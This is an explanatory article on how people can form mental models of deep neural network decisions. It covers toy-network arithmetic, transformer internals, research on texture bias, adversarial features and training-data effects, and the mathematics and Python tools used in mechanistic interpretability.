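# Building mental models of how deep neural networks reach decisions

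## What happens inside a neural network when it makes a decision?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple calculations. The results depend on the network's weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. A large language model has hundreds of billions of them. An automatic procedure called training finds the weights by correcting them a little at a time over many examples. Programmers choose the network's layout, the examples and the training procedure, but they do not write the rule that the finished network uses to tell a cat from a dog, or to put "Tokyo" after "The capital of Japan is".

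A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and activations are the numbers the network computes along the way for a particular input. Anyone who has the weights can print every activation, but the printout explains very little. For GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, following the calculation for a single word means tracing roughly 175 billion multiplications, so a person needs something much smaller to reason with.

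### What a mental model has to do

In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Researchers who study how people use computers later adopted the idea. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a mental model as a person's internal representation of a system, which grows through use and helps the person reason about the system, predict it and decide what to do with it.

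A mental model can leave out nearly all of a system's inner workings. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody needs to understand thermodynamics to work a refrigerator's controls. But the model must let people work out how the system would react if an input changed. The study tested how well people can do this, using 1,250 participants and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant saw a feed of political posts ranked by one algorithm, without being told how it worked, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. People did best when they recognised the idea behind the ranking, when that idea was a single, coherent one, and when the algorithm applied it much as they would. They could predict some algorithms that ran on large language models, but were close to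 chance on some that simply counted words.

So size alone does not make a system unpredictable. But the participants only chose between pairs of posts, in one domain, and a person who predicts a network by asking "what would I do?" cannot tell in advance where the network will decide differently. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the computations inside networks, therefore set a higher standard. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it.

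A mental model of a network is an account simple enough for a person to hold in mind and exact enough to predict what the network will do on new inputs and after an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to something inside it. Such an account is judged by how well it predicts, not by its elegance, so even a crude rule qualifies if it predicts well within known limits. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) similarly argues that trust in a model rests on a user's ability to forecast its behavior on future inputs.

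### The arithmetic

A vector is a list of numbers, such as (3, 4). A vector with two entries can be drawn as an arrow. The arrow for (3, 4) goes 3 across and 4 up, so its length is 5 by the Pythagorean theorem. Vectors add entry by entry, so (3, 4) + (1, −2) = (4, 2).

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results, so (3, 4) · (4, 3) = 12 + 12 = 24. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the product of the vectors' lengths, here 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so it measures only how closely their directions agree. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

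A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying a vector by a matrix means taking its dot product with each row. If the rows are (2, 0) and (1, −1), the vector (3, 4) becomes (6, −1). In *The Little Book of Deep Learning*, a short textbook, Fleuret suggests reading the results as matching scores between the input and the rows. This reading is useful because most of a network's computation is this operation, usually with a constant, the bias, added to each result.

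Multiplying by several matrices in a row is the same as multiplying by one matrix, just as multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6. Networks avoid this by applying a nonlinear function between the multiplications. The most common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so (6, −1) becomes (6, 0). A neuron computes a dot product, adds a bias and applies the nonlinear function to get a single number.

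### A network small enough to do by hand

Imagine two smoke sensors, each with a reading x1 or x2 between 0 (off) and 1 (on), and a network with one hidden neuron, h, between the sensors and the output, y:

h = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

y = 1 − h

The network computes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), and an alarm sounds when y exceeds 0.5. The sensors and the alarm are added for illustration, but the arithmetic comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which uses it to show how easily a person can misjudge which inputs mattered.

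| x1 | x2 | 1 − x1 − x2 | h | y | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | yes |

As the readings rise from zero, y equals their sum until the sum reaches 1. The neuron's output is then zero and cannot go lower, so y stays at 1, and the second sensor adds nothing if the first is already on. If both sensors are on and an investigator switches off sensor 1 to see whether it mattered, y is still 1. The same happens when sensor 1 is restored and sensor 2 is switched off. An investigator relying on these two tests would conclude that neither sensor contributed to the alarm.

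The gradient is a finer version of the same test. It measures how fast the output changes when each input changes slightly. When the sensors read 0.2 and 0.1, raising either reading by 0.01 raises y by 0.01, so the gradient is (1, 1). When both sensors are fully on, the gradient is (0, 0).

One mental model of this network is "the alarm sounds if either sensor is on." It gets every on-off case right but doesn't cover readings of 0.3 and 0.3, where the alarm sounds because y is 0.6, even though neither sensor is close to fully on. Another model, "the alarm sounds if the readings add up to more than 0.5," predicts every output correctly.

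The sum of the readings still doesn't predict what happens when we change the hidden neuron directly. That neuron is high when both sensors are off, and it keeps the alarm silent. Forcing it to 0 sounds the alarm even with both sensors off, and forcing it to 1 keeps the alarm silent whatever the sensors read. No explanation based only on the sum could predict this, because a second network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), gives the same output for every pair of readings, yet forcing its hidden neurons to 0 silences the alarm. Even complete knowledge of a network's behaviour is therefore not enough to determine what happens inside it.

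### How training sets the weights

The alarm network's weights look like the work of a person, but training could have found them. Write the neuron as ReLU(1 − w·x1 − x2) and suppose that w starts at 0.2, where it should be 1. With only sensor 1 on, y is then 0.2, and the alarm wrongly stays off. Training needs a measure of error, the loss, and a common choice is the squared difference between the output and the right answer: (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is −1.6, which means that the loss falls as w rises. Gradient descent moves the weight a small way downhill:

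new w = old w − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.25, w goes from 0.2 to 0.6. The output is now 0.6 and the alarm sounds. The next two steps take w to 0.8 and then 0.9, and it continues to approach 1. An example with both sensors on would not have changed w, because the output is already flat there and the gradient is zero.

Real training does this to every weight at once. After each forward pass, a backward pass starts from the loss and moves back through the layers, computing the gradient for every weight. This takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. Each step uses a small batch of examples, and according to Fleuret, training usually takes several million steps.

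Developers supply examples and a loss, and training produces weights that implement a rule fitting those examples. Nobody writes the rule itself, such as "sound the alarm if either sensor is on". Sharkey and colleagues note that developers need only design the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The loss is also usually a stand-in for what developers want, chosen partly because it has a usable gradient. Gradient descent does not select for a rule that a person would recognise over another that scores equally well.

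### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. An example prompt is "The capital of Japan is".

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. These five words would probably make five tokens, but a rare surname might take three or four. The network then looks up each token in the embedding, a large table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-3, each row has 12,288 numbers. The network adds to each of the five rows a vector that encodes the token's position in the text, because attention, described below, would otherwise be unaffected by word order.

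These five vectors are the start of the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes it as a shared memory. The stream does no processing of its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) observes that its value at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. A layer can remove something only by adding its negative.

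Removing all of a transformer's layers helps show what they are for. Without them, the model goes straight from the current token to a prediction, and Elhage and colleagues show that the best it can do is reproduce how often each token follows the current one, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". This doesn't work for the prompt about Japan, because the prediction comes from the last position, which holds only "is" and no information about Japan.

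Attention heads move information between positions. At every position, a head multiplies the stream by three matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at "is" with the key at each position up to and including "is", divides by a constant to keep the numbers moderate, and turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The head then averages the values in those proportions, so if the key at "Japan" matches best and gets a share of 0.9, most of what the head adds to the stream at "is" comes from "Japan". The query and key matrices determine where the information comes from, while the value matrix and a final output matrix determine what the head copies and how it writes it. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, and the heads within a layer work in parallel and add up their results.

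In each layer, the heads are followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. It works like the smoke alarm, but on a much larger scale. Each hidden neuron takes a dot product with the stream, adds a bias and applies a bend (in GPT-3, a smoothed ReLU). A second matrix then turns the neurons' activations into a vector that is added to the stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so GPT-3 has 49,152 per layer and about 4.7 million in all. A hypothetical neuron might respond when "capital" and "Japan" are both present and push the stream towards "Tokyo", but it is harder to determine what single neurons in real models represent.

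After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. The dot product with each row is that token's logit, its raw score for being the next token. Since the final stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step just before the end, so every head and every MLP raises or lowers the score for "Tokyo" by some amount.

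The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Suppose that the vocabulary had only three words:

| Word | Logit | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 5 | 148.4 | 0.867 |
| Kyoto | 3 | 20.1 | 0.117 |
| Paris | 1 | 2.7 | 0.016 |

The probabilities that softmax produces depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, and a difference of 2 always makes one word about 7.4 times as likely as the other. Attention heads also use softmax to turn their scores into weights that sum to 1.

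Finally, the program running the model picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so it picks "Tokyo" about 87 times in 100. It adds the token to the prompt and runs the network again for the next one.

Training uses the same probabilities. The loss for a language model is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In this example, the loss is 0.14 if that token was "Tokyo" and 2.14 if it was "Kyoto". The text supplies the right answers, so training can use enormous amounts of it. The trained model continues documents but is not yet an assistant, so developers train it further. In the method that Fleuret describes, people write good responses or rate the model's own, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and further training adjusts the model's weights to make responses with high predicted ratings more likely.

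### What counts as the decision

A classifier's decision is easy to identify. ResNet-50, an image classifier, produces one logit for each of 1,000 classes, and its decision is the class with the highest logit. The smoke alarm's decision is whether y exceeds 0.5. Both networks produce one answer from one forward pass on one input. Asking why ResNet-50 classified an image as a wolf rather than a husky means asking why the wolf logit was higher than the husky logit.

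When explaining a language model's output, it helps to specify whether the question is about the probabilities or the token drawn. If "Kyoto" had been drawn in the example above, part of the explanation would be luck. The network's computation would explain why "Kyoto" had a probability of 12% and not 1%. A full reply takes many such draws, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an unlucky early word can affect everything after it.

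An agent's decision can span many forward passes. A program runs a language model in a loop, carries out the actions that the model writes, such as opening a file or searching the web, and feeds the results back in as new text. Reinforcement learning theory describes this as a policy, a function that picks an action in each situation, and training favours policies whose actions lead to high total reward later on. But in practice, a decision such as deleting a folder may originate in a search result at step 3 and a written plan at step 10, with the command itself at step 40. Thousands of forward passes lie in between, and no single set of activations contains the whole decision. By step 40 the plan may have made the command almost certain, so a perfect account of that last forward pass would explain little about why the agent deleted the folder.

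Sanchez and colleagues expect agents to make mental models harder to form, because these systems are opaque, adapt as they go and act on people's behalf across files, applications and the web. In their example, a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, which version-control software skips, may send sensitive data to an outside company. This mistake is about the software around the network, which controls what text goes in and which actions take effect, rather than about weights or activations. A mental model of an agent therefore has to cover that software as well.

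## Why do neural networks defy ordinary intuition?

People usually predict what an unfamiliar machine will do from its purpose. A lever beside a car seat probably adjusts the seat, because somebody put it there to do that. People predict each other by imagining themselves in the same position. Neither habit works reliably on a neural network, because its parts have no assigned purposes and it often makes mistakes that a person wouldn't.

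### Nobody wrote a specification

An engineer puzzled by ordinary software can read the source code and its comments, or ask the programmer, but a trained network has no equivalent of these.

Training can also produce a method that no person would choose. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which describe numbers in terms of waves. Researchers recognised this only afterwards. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, models also sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task, for no apparent reason. Knowing how a network handles one case is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle another.

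### Too many cases to check

DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of large language models. A person reading one weight per second would need about 21,000 years to read them all, and more than 1,100 years to read just the ones used for a single token.

A network can be in far more states than it has weights. A ReLU neuron is either on (above zero) or off, and each on-off pattern gives the network a different formula. The smoke alarm's single neuron allows two formulas, y = x1 + x2 when it is on and y = 1 when it is off. Every extra neuron can double the number of patterns, so 10 neurons allow 1,024, 40 allow about a trillion, and 300 allow about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some patterns may be impossible if the network has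 few inputs. With two inputs, for instance, 300 neurons can produce at most 45,151 patterns. But with 300 or more inputs, every pattern can occur, and each layer of GPT-3 has more than 12,000 inputs.

The space of possible inputs to a neural network grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, a problem that Chris Olah's 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* calls the curse of dimensionality. Olah argues that considering only realistic inputs helps less than one might hope, since almost any object could enter a photograph from any side. But a large number of cases is unmanageable only for someone who has to check them one at a time. People trust column addition without testing every possible sum because one rule covers them all. The difficulty is finding out whether a network follows such rules, and whether people would recognise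 them.

### Cues that people ignore

In the 2010s, a common explanation of image classifiers was that they combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this by putting shape and texture in conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and picked one of 16 categories. Four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified the same images.

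Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. ResNet-50's top answer for the cat was "Indian elephant". Many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

The bias toward texture came largely from the training images. When the team repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, texture no longer indicated the right label, and a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose shape over texture 81% of the time. So someone who knew only the network's architecture could not have predicted which cue it would use.

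In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied cues that, unlike texture, people cannot see. An adversarial example is an input with a change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a network misclassify it. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that these changes alter real but fragile evidence about the class, whereas researchers had tended to regard the errors as glitches.

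Their definitions make this precise. The two possible labels are +1 and −1, and a feature is any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if the label times the feature is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst possible small change to every image. Suppose the average is 0.5 for two features, and the worst changes lower it to 0.4 for the first and −1.5 for the second. The first feature is robust, while the second now points to the wrong class on average. The two are equally useful on unchanged images, so nothing in ordinary training favors the robust one.

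To test whether networks learn such non-robust features, the team took images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They picked a new class for each image at random, altered the image imperceptibly until an ordinary network put it in that class, and changed its label to match. To a person, most of the labels in the resulting training set look wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, the team chose each new label according to the image's true class, so the visible content consistently pointed to a wrong answer, and the new network still classified 43.7% of the test photographs correctly.

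Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the process that produced the decision. This may be too pessimistic. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of things that people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Some adversarial examples may also contain no evidence about the class. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights. The relabelling experiment shows that networks can learn from evidence people cannot see, but it does not show that such evidence causes every odd error.

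The classifiers in these experiments are now old. Newer vision tests mostly measure accuracy, so they cannot settle whether the preference for texture persists, but they show that a model's ability at one visual task is a poor guide to its ability at another. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which covers 21 basic visual abilities, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception. Before the benchmark added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models tested had failed the same 16% of questions on all three runs, including 61.8% of the counting questions.

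### Skill follows the training data

A person who can decode a message by moving every letter back 13 places can also do it by moving them back 12. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13. With a shift of 12, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The method is the same, but the 13-place shift, known as rot-13, is more than 100 times as common in Internet text, partly because people use it to hide spoilers.

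*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that a language model remains autoregressive, meaning that it predicts the next word, even when people use it for something else. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected it to do better on common tasks, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if a fixed rule determines that answer. To test the second prediction, they took 100 sentences from a news site, swapped some words for unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the original sentences from rot-13 and 13% of the shuffled ones.

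Bayes' rule suggests why:

P(answer | message) is proportional to P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second how common the answer is as text. A perfect decoder gives every wrong answer a fit of zero, so how common it is makes no difference. But a network's estimates are slightly off. If it gives the right but odd sentence a fit of 0.9 and a wrong but ordinary one a fit of 0.01, and the ordinary sentence is 1,000 times as common, the ordinary sentence scores 10 and the right one only 0.9. McCoy and colleagues claim that unlikely answers are harder for models than likely ones, not that the network literally performs this calculation or that models cannot decode ciphers.

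Training for reasoning weakens the effect. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, learned to write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of five tasks. But the gap returned when they made the tasks harder, such as by having it sort words that all began with the same letter. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It made acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters.

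Unfamiliarity can have a large effect on how well models program, but results can date quickly. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 programming problems. In Python, the best models solved all of them. In five obscure languages, no model solved more than about 11% in any one language, even with the documentation in the prompt. Some of this difficulty comes from the languages' design rather than their unfamiliarity, because their inventors made them awkward on purpose. A follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, let models work as agents that could edit files and run code in four of the languages. The strongest models often wrote Python programs that generated the obscure code instead of writing it directly. GPT-5.4, one of the models from the first study, now solved nearly every problem. It would therefore have been badly wrong to conclude from the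 first test that GPT-5.4 couldn't program in these languages, although it still relied on Python, the language it knew best.

What people find difficult is sometimes a good guide to what models find difficult. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) had people and six reasoning models choose between pairs of content-moderation cases. When both cases contained the same slur, people took 31% longer and the models' reasoning was 51% to 306% longer. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a similar link when the task was to infer the best explanation for some facts. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used made-up words, found no general correspondence between people's response times and the length of models' reasoning. The match seems to depend on the task, so it needs checking for each one.

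The clearest recent evidence that people and models find different tasks difficult comes from Google. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did especially badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people. Across 19 categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly reversed rankings. The team built the test from questions that at least one model had failed, so it does not show how often models fail in everyday use.

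Each question came in four versions that differed only in details such as names or layout. Among the 12 best models, when a set of four produced any errors, they were usually confined to a single version, which is surprising if you expect a model that can solve one version to solve them all. In one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Across all 18 models, that version produced 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three together produced 11 in 324.

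How much this matters to a user depends on whether the errors repeat. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.9% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% correctly on all four. When it got a question wrong, it usually did so on every try, so a user could learn where it fails. The much weaker GPT-6 Luna scored 85.4% and 60.9%, so it got about a quarter of the questions right on some tries and wrong on others.

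In about 8% of wrong answers, according to an AI judge, the model had solved a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that had changed. The next-word account would predict these errors, but it explains less about the 73% of wrong answers that came from misreading images.

### A decision without a single reason

Even when every component's contribution to a network's decision is known, there may be no single component responsible for it. Asking why the network made the decision assumes that there is one. A logit is a sum, and in GPT-3 more than 9,000 attention heads and MLPs contribute to it. Suppose that "Tokyo" leads "Kyoto" by 2 because 100 components each add 0.03 to the lead and 20 each subtract 0.05. Removing any one of them leaves the lead between 1.97 and 2.05, so "Tokyo" remains about seven times as likely as "Kyoto". Removing all 100 that favor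 "Tokyo" makes "Kyoto" more likely.

Some real classifiers work much like this. BagNets are image classifiers that can use only small patches of a picture, so they cannot relate distant parts to each other. Geirhos and colleagues report that a BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50, when there were 1,000 possible classes. A patch that size is too small to show a whole dog, so the evidence must come from many small pieces of fur and background. Removing parts of a network to see which ones matter can also mislead, because the network may contain backup components that take over.

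A sum of many small terms can still have a short description. Air pressure in a tyre comes from countless molecular collisions, yet one number summarises them well. Suppose a network's answer is the sum of a hundred small terms. If most of them depended on the word "Japan", then "because the prompt mentions Japan" would be a good explanation of the answer, but if each depended on something different, no short description would cover them all.

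### Must there be a short explanation?

Olah compares a network to a compiled program, which consists of machine instructions translated from a programmer's source code. The weights are like the instructions, the architecture is like the processor, and the activations are like the computer's memory. Reverse engineers can understand even very large compiled programs without trying every input, because the code is a finite description of what the program does on all of them. Olah doesn't expect the resulting explanation to be short, and he thinks understanding a network should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

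As he says himself, the comparison works only if activations can be divided into variables that make sense separately. A reverse engineer has to divide a program's memory in the same way, because an instruction such as y = x + 5 means nothing until one knows what x and y stand for.

Sharkey and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a network's obvious divisions are the right units for understanding it. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, some representations may spread across layers, and whole layers seem too coarse. They conclude that the parts in the architecture diagram are the wrong ones and that methods for finding better ones lack solid theoretical foundations, but not that readable parts are absent. The analogy with a compiled program is also imperfect, because the program started as text in which someone had named the variables. The reverse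 engineer therefore knows that there is something to recover, while nobody knows this in advance about a network.

A network also need not have a short, exact description. A page of 3,000 characters, drawn from 100 symbols, can hold 10^6,000 different texts, while the weights of a model like DeepSeek-R1 have more than 10^1,000,000,000,000 possible settings. Many settings compute the same thing, but one-page descriptions could still cover only a tiny fraction of the possible networks. Training doesn't pick networks at random, however, and the clock-arithmetic network shows that it can produce an orderly method that nobody designed. But clock arithmetic has a tidy mathematical structure, which much of language may lack.

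An incomplete account of a neural network can still be short and useful. For example, GPT-4 decodes a message more accurately when the answer is likely text. McCoy and colleagues derived this from the training task without inspecting any weights. It predicts which messages GPT-4 will have trouble decoding, but not what would happen if someone switched off a particular neuron.

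## What mathematics and computing does a person need?

A person has to work with a network's internals to predict what happens when someone switches off a neuron. This work requires linear algebra, a little calculus and probability, and enough Python to run experiments. Neel Nanda's *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), a widely read guide for beginners, ranks linear algebra as far more important than the rest and advises against studying other branches of mathematics except for fun.

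### Reading a direction

Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 5, and an investigator suspects that the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, tracks whether a text is about Japan. The dot product of the activations (5, 5) with that direction is 3 + 4 = 7, which is how far they extend along it. Multiplying the direction by 7 gives the projection, (4.2, 5.6). Subtracting the projection from the activations leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the direction. Researchers use this subtraction to erase one direction without changing anything perpendicular to it.

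A change of basis describes the same activation with new axes. If two neurons each have an activation of 5, together they give the vector (5, 5). On the axes (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), that vector becomes (7, 1), so nearly all of the activation lies along one axis. Someone who inspected the neurons one at a time would miss this. The algebra works for any set of perpendicular axes, so only experiments can show which ones the network uses.

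### Why three-dimensional intuition misleads

The cosine between two random directions has a typical size of 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions, a common width for the residual stream of a model with about 7 billion weights. To see why, rotate the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first entry of the second vector. That vector has length 1, so the squares of its n entries add up to 1. Because its direction is random, no entry tends to be larger than the others, so each square averages 1/n. A typical entry therefore has size 1/√n, which is 1/64 when n is 4,096.

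At most n directions can be mutually perpendicular in n dimensions, but when n is large, allowing a slight overlap makes room for vastly more. In three dimensions, only three directions can keep all their cosines between −0.1 and 0.1. In 4,096 dimensions, a random pair has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of falling outside that range. A set of 20,000 random directions contains about 200 million pairs, and the chance that at least one pair falls outside the range is about 3%. With careful selection, more than a billion directions would fit.

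A network can therefore represent many more features than it has neurons, although this doesn't prove that it does. Small overlaps between directions also add up. If 1,000 other random directions are active at strength 1, reading one direction picks up noise of about √1,000 × 0.016, or 0.5, which is half the strength of a real signal.

In 4,096 dimensions, even a cosine as small as 0.1 is more than six times the typical value for two random vectors. It may still mean little, because real activations are not random and often share a large common component. This component can give the activations for two unrelated prompts a high cosine, so the fair comparison is with other pairs of real activations.

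### What a weight matrix passes on

A weight matrix is hard to interpret because multiplying a vector by it usually stretches and turns the vector at once. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into separate channels, each with an input direction, an output direction and a gain, called the singular value. Each channel takes how far the input extends along its input direction, multiplies that by the gain and outputs the result along its output direction. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions.

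The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) turns (1, 1) into (4, 4), a gain of 4, and (1, −1) into (2, −2), a gain of 2. The input (3, 1) equals 2(1, 1) + (1, −1), so the output is 2(4, 4) + (2, −2) = (10, 6). Multiplying the matrix by (3, 1) directly gives the same result.

A matrix discards any part of its input that lies along a direction with zero gain. Each attention head in GPT-3 discards most directions this way. It reduces the 12,288 numbers in the residual stream to a value vector of 128, so it can copy at most 128 independent directions from one token, such as "Japan", to another, such as "is". Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds these directions, but they may not match anything a person would recognise, because SVD makes them perpendicular and a network's features may overlap. A direction with high gain also has no effect if the activations never point along it.

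### How a change moves the outputs

The smoke alarm had one output, so its gradient was a single row of numbers. With several outputs, the gradients form a matrix, the Jacobian, which has a row for each output and a column for each input. Suppose that two activations, a and b, set two logits, with "Tokyo" scoring a × b and "Kyoto" scoring a². When a is 2 and b is 3, the logits are 6 and 4, and the Jacobian is:

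| | per unit of a | per unit of b |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 3 | 2 |
| Kyoto | 4 | 0 |

The first column of the Jacobian predicts that raising a by 0.1 will add 0.3 to the "Tokyo" logit and 0.4 to the "Kyoto" logit, giving 6.3 and 4.4. The true values are 6.3 and 4.41. If a rises by 1.5 instead, the Jacobian predicts 10.5 and 10, with "Tokyo" still ahead, but the true logits are 10.5 and 12.25, so "Kyoto" wins. A Jacobian is reliable only for small changes around the input where it was computed.

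Computing a full Jacobian also takes many backward passes. Between two layers of width 4,096, the matrix has about 17 million entries for a single token and requires 4,096 passes, one per row. Researchers often want only one row, such as the effect on the gap between "Tokyo" and "Kyoto", which takes a single pass. The Jacobian lens, a method for translating middle-layer activations into words, is named after this matrix.

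After an edit, investigators also need to know how far the predictions moved overall. Checking whether the top word changed is too crude, since its probability could fall from 87% to 50% without any change in rank. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution before the edit, P, with the one after it, Q:

KL = sum over all words of P(word) × ln(P(word) / Q(word))

The KL divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical. If an edit lowers the logit for "Tokyo" from 5 to 3 in the earlier three-word example, the probabilities go from 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 to 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the KL divergence is 0.35. This is the average extra loss from using the edited network to predict words drawn from the original one. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.45, so researchers have to state which order they used. The KL divergence also doesn't show which words' probabilities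 changed, and a harmless shift between two synonyms can score as high as a change of meaning.

### Controls and baselines

A large effect means little without a comparison. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) uses activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another, to test what makes three small models ask for help. One control replaced activations with themselves, which should change nothing, so any effect would point to a bug. Another made random changes of the same size, because a large enough change in any direction may alter an answer.

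They also chose which layers to patch using 128 questions, then tested those layers on 512 other questions. Searching and testing on the same questions favors layers that looked important by chance. If each of 32 irrelevant layers independently has a 5% chance of looking important, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^32, or 81%.

### Getting inside a running model

Researchers do most of this work in Python with PyTorch, a library that handles large arrays of numbers, runs calculations on graphics processors (GPUs) and computes gradients automatically. PyTorch lets a programmer attach a hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen part of the network finishes its calculation. The hook receives that part's output and can save it or replace it. If the hook replaces the output, every later layer works from the replacement.

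This requires access to the weights. Closed models usually return only text, so outside researchers mostly study open-weight models that anyone can download, such as GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

The Python library nnsight lets people write such interventions without handling hooks themselves. On GPT-2, for example:

```python
with model.trace("The capital of Japan is"):
    stream = model.transformer.h[6].output.save()
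    model.transformer.h[8].mlp.output[:] = 0
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

Python counts from 0, so this code saves the residual stream after the seventh layer, turns off the MLP in the ninth and saves the resulting logits. nnsight works with any PyTorch network, and with one extra setting, the same code runs on a remote server that hosts models too large for the user's machine.

TransformerLens gives corresponding parts of different models the same names, so one experiment can run on many of them. Its developers used to do this by rewriting each model, and support for new models lagged. According to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), the library now wraps the original code from Hugging Face, the main public collection of models, and supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models. Older versions also rescaled and recentred the weights on loading, but version 3.0 does this only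 on request. Someone following an old tutorial may therefore see different activations even though the model's predictions are the same. At its release, version 3.0 couldn't yet spread a model over several GPUs, so nnsight was the safer choice for very large models.

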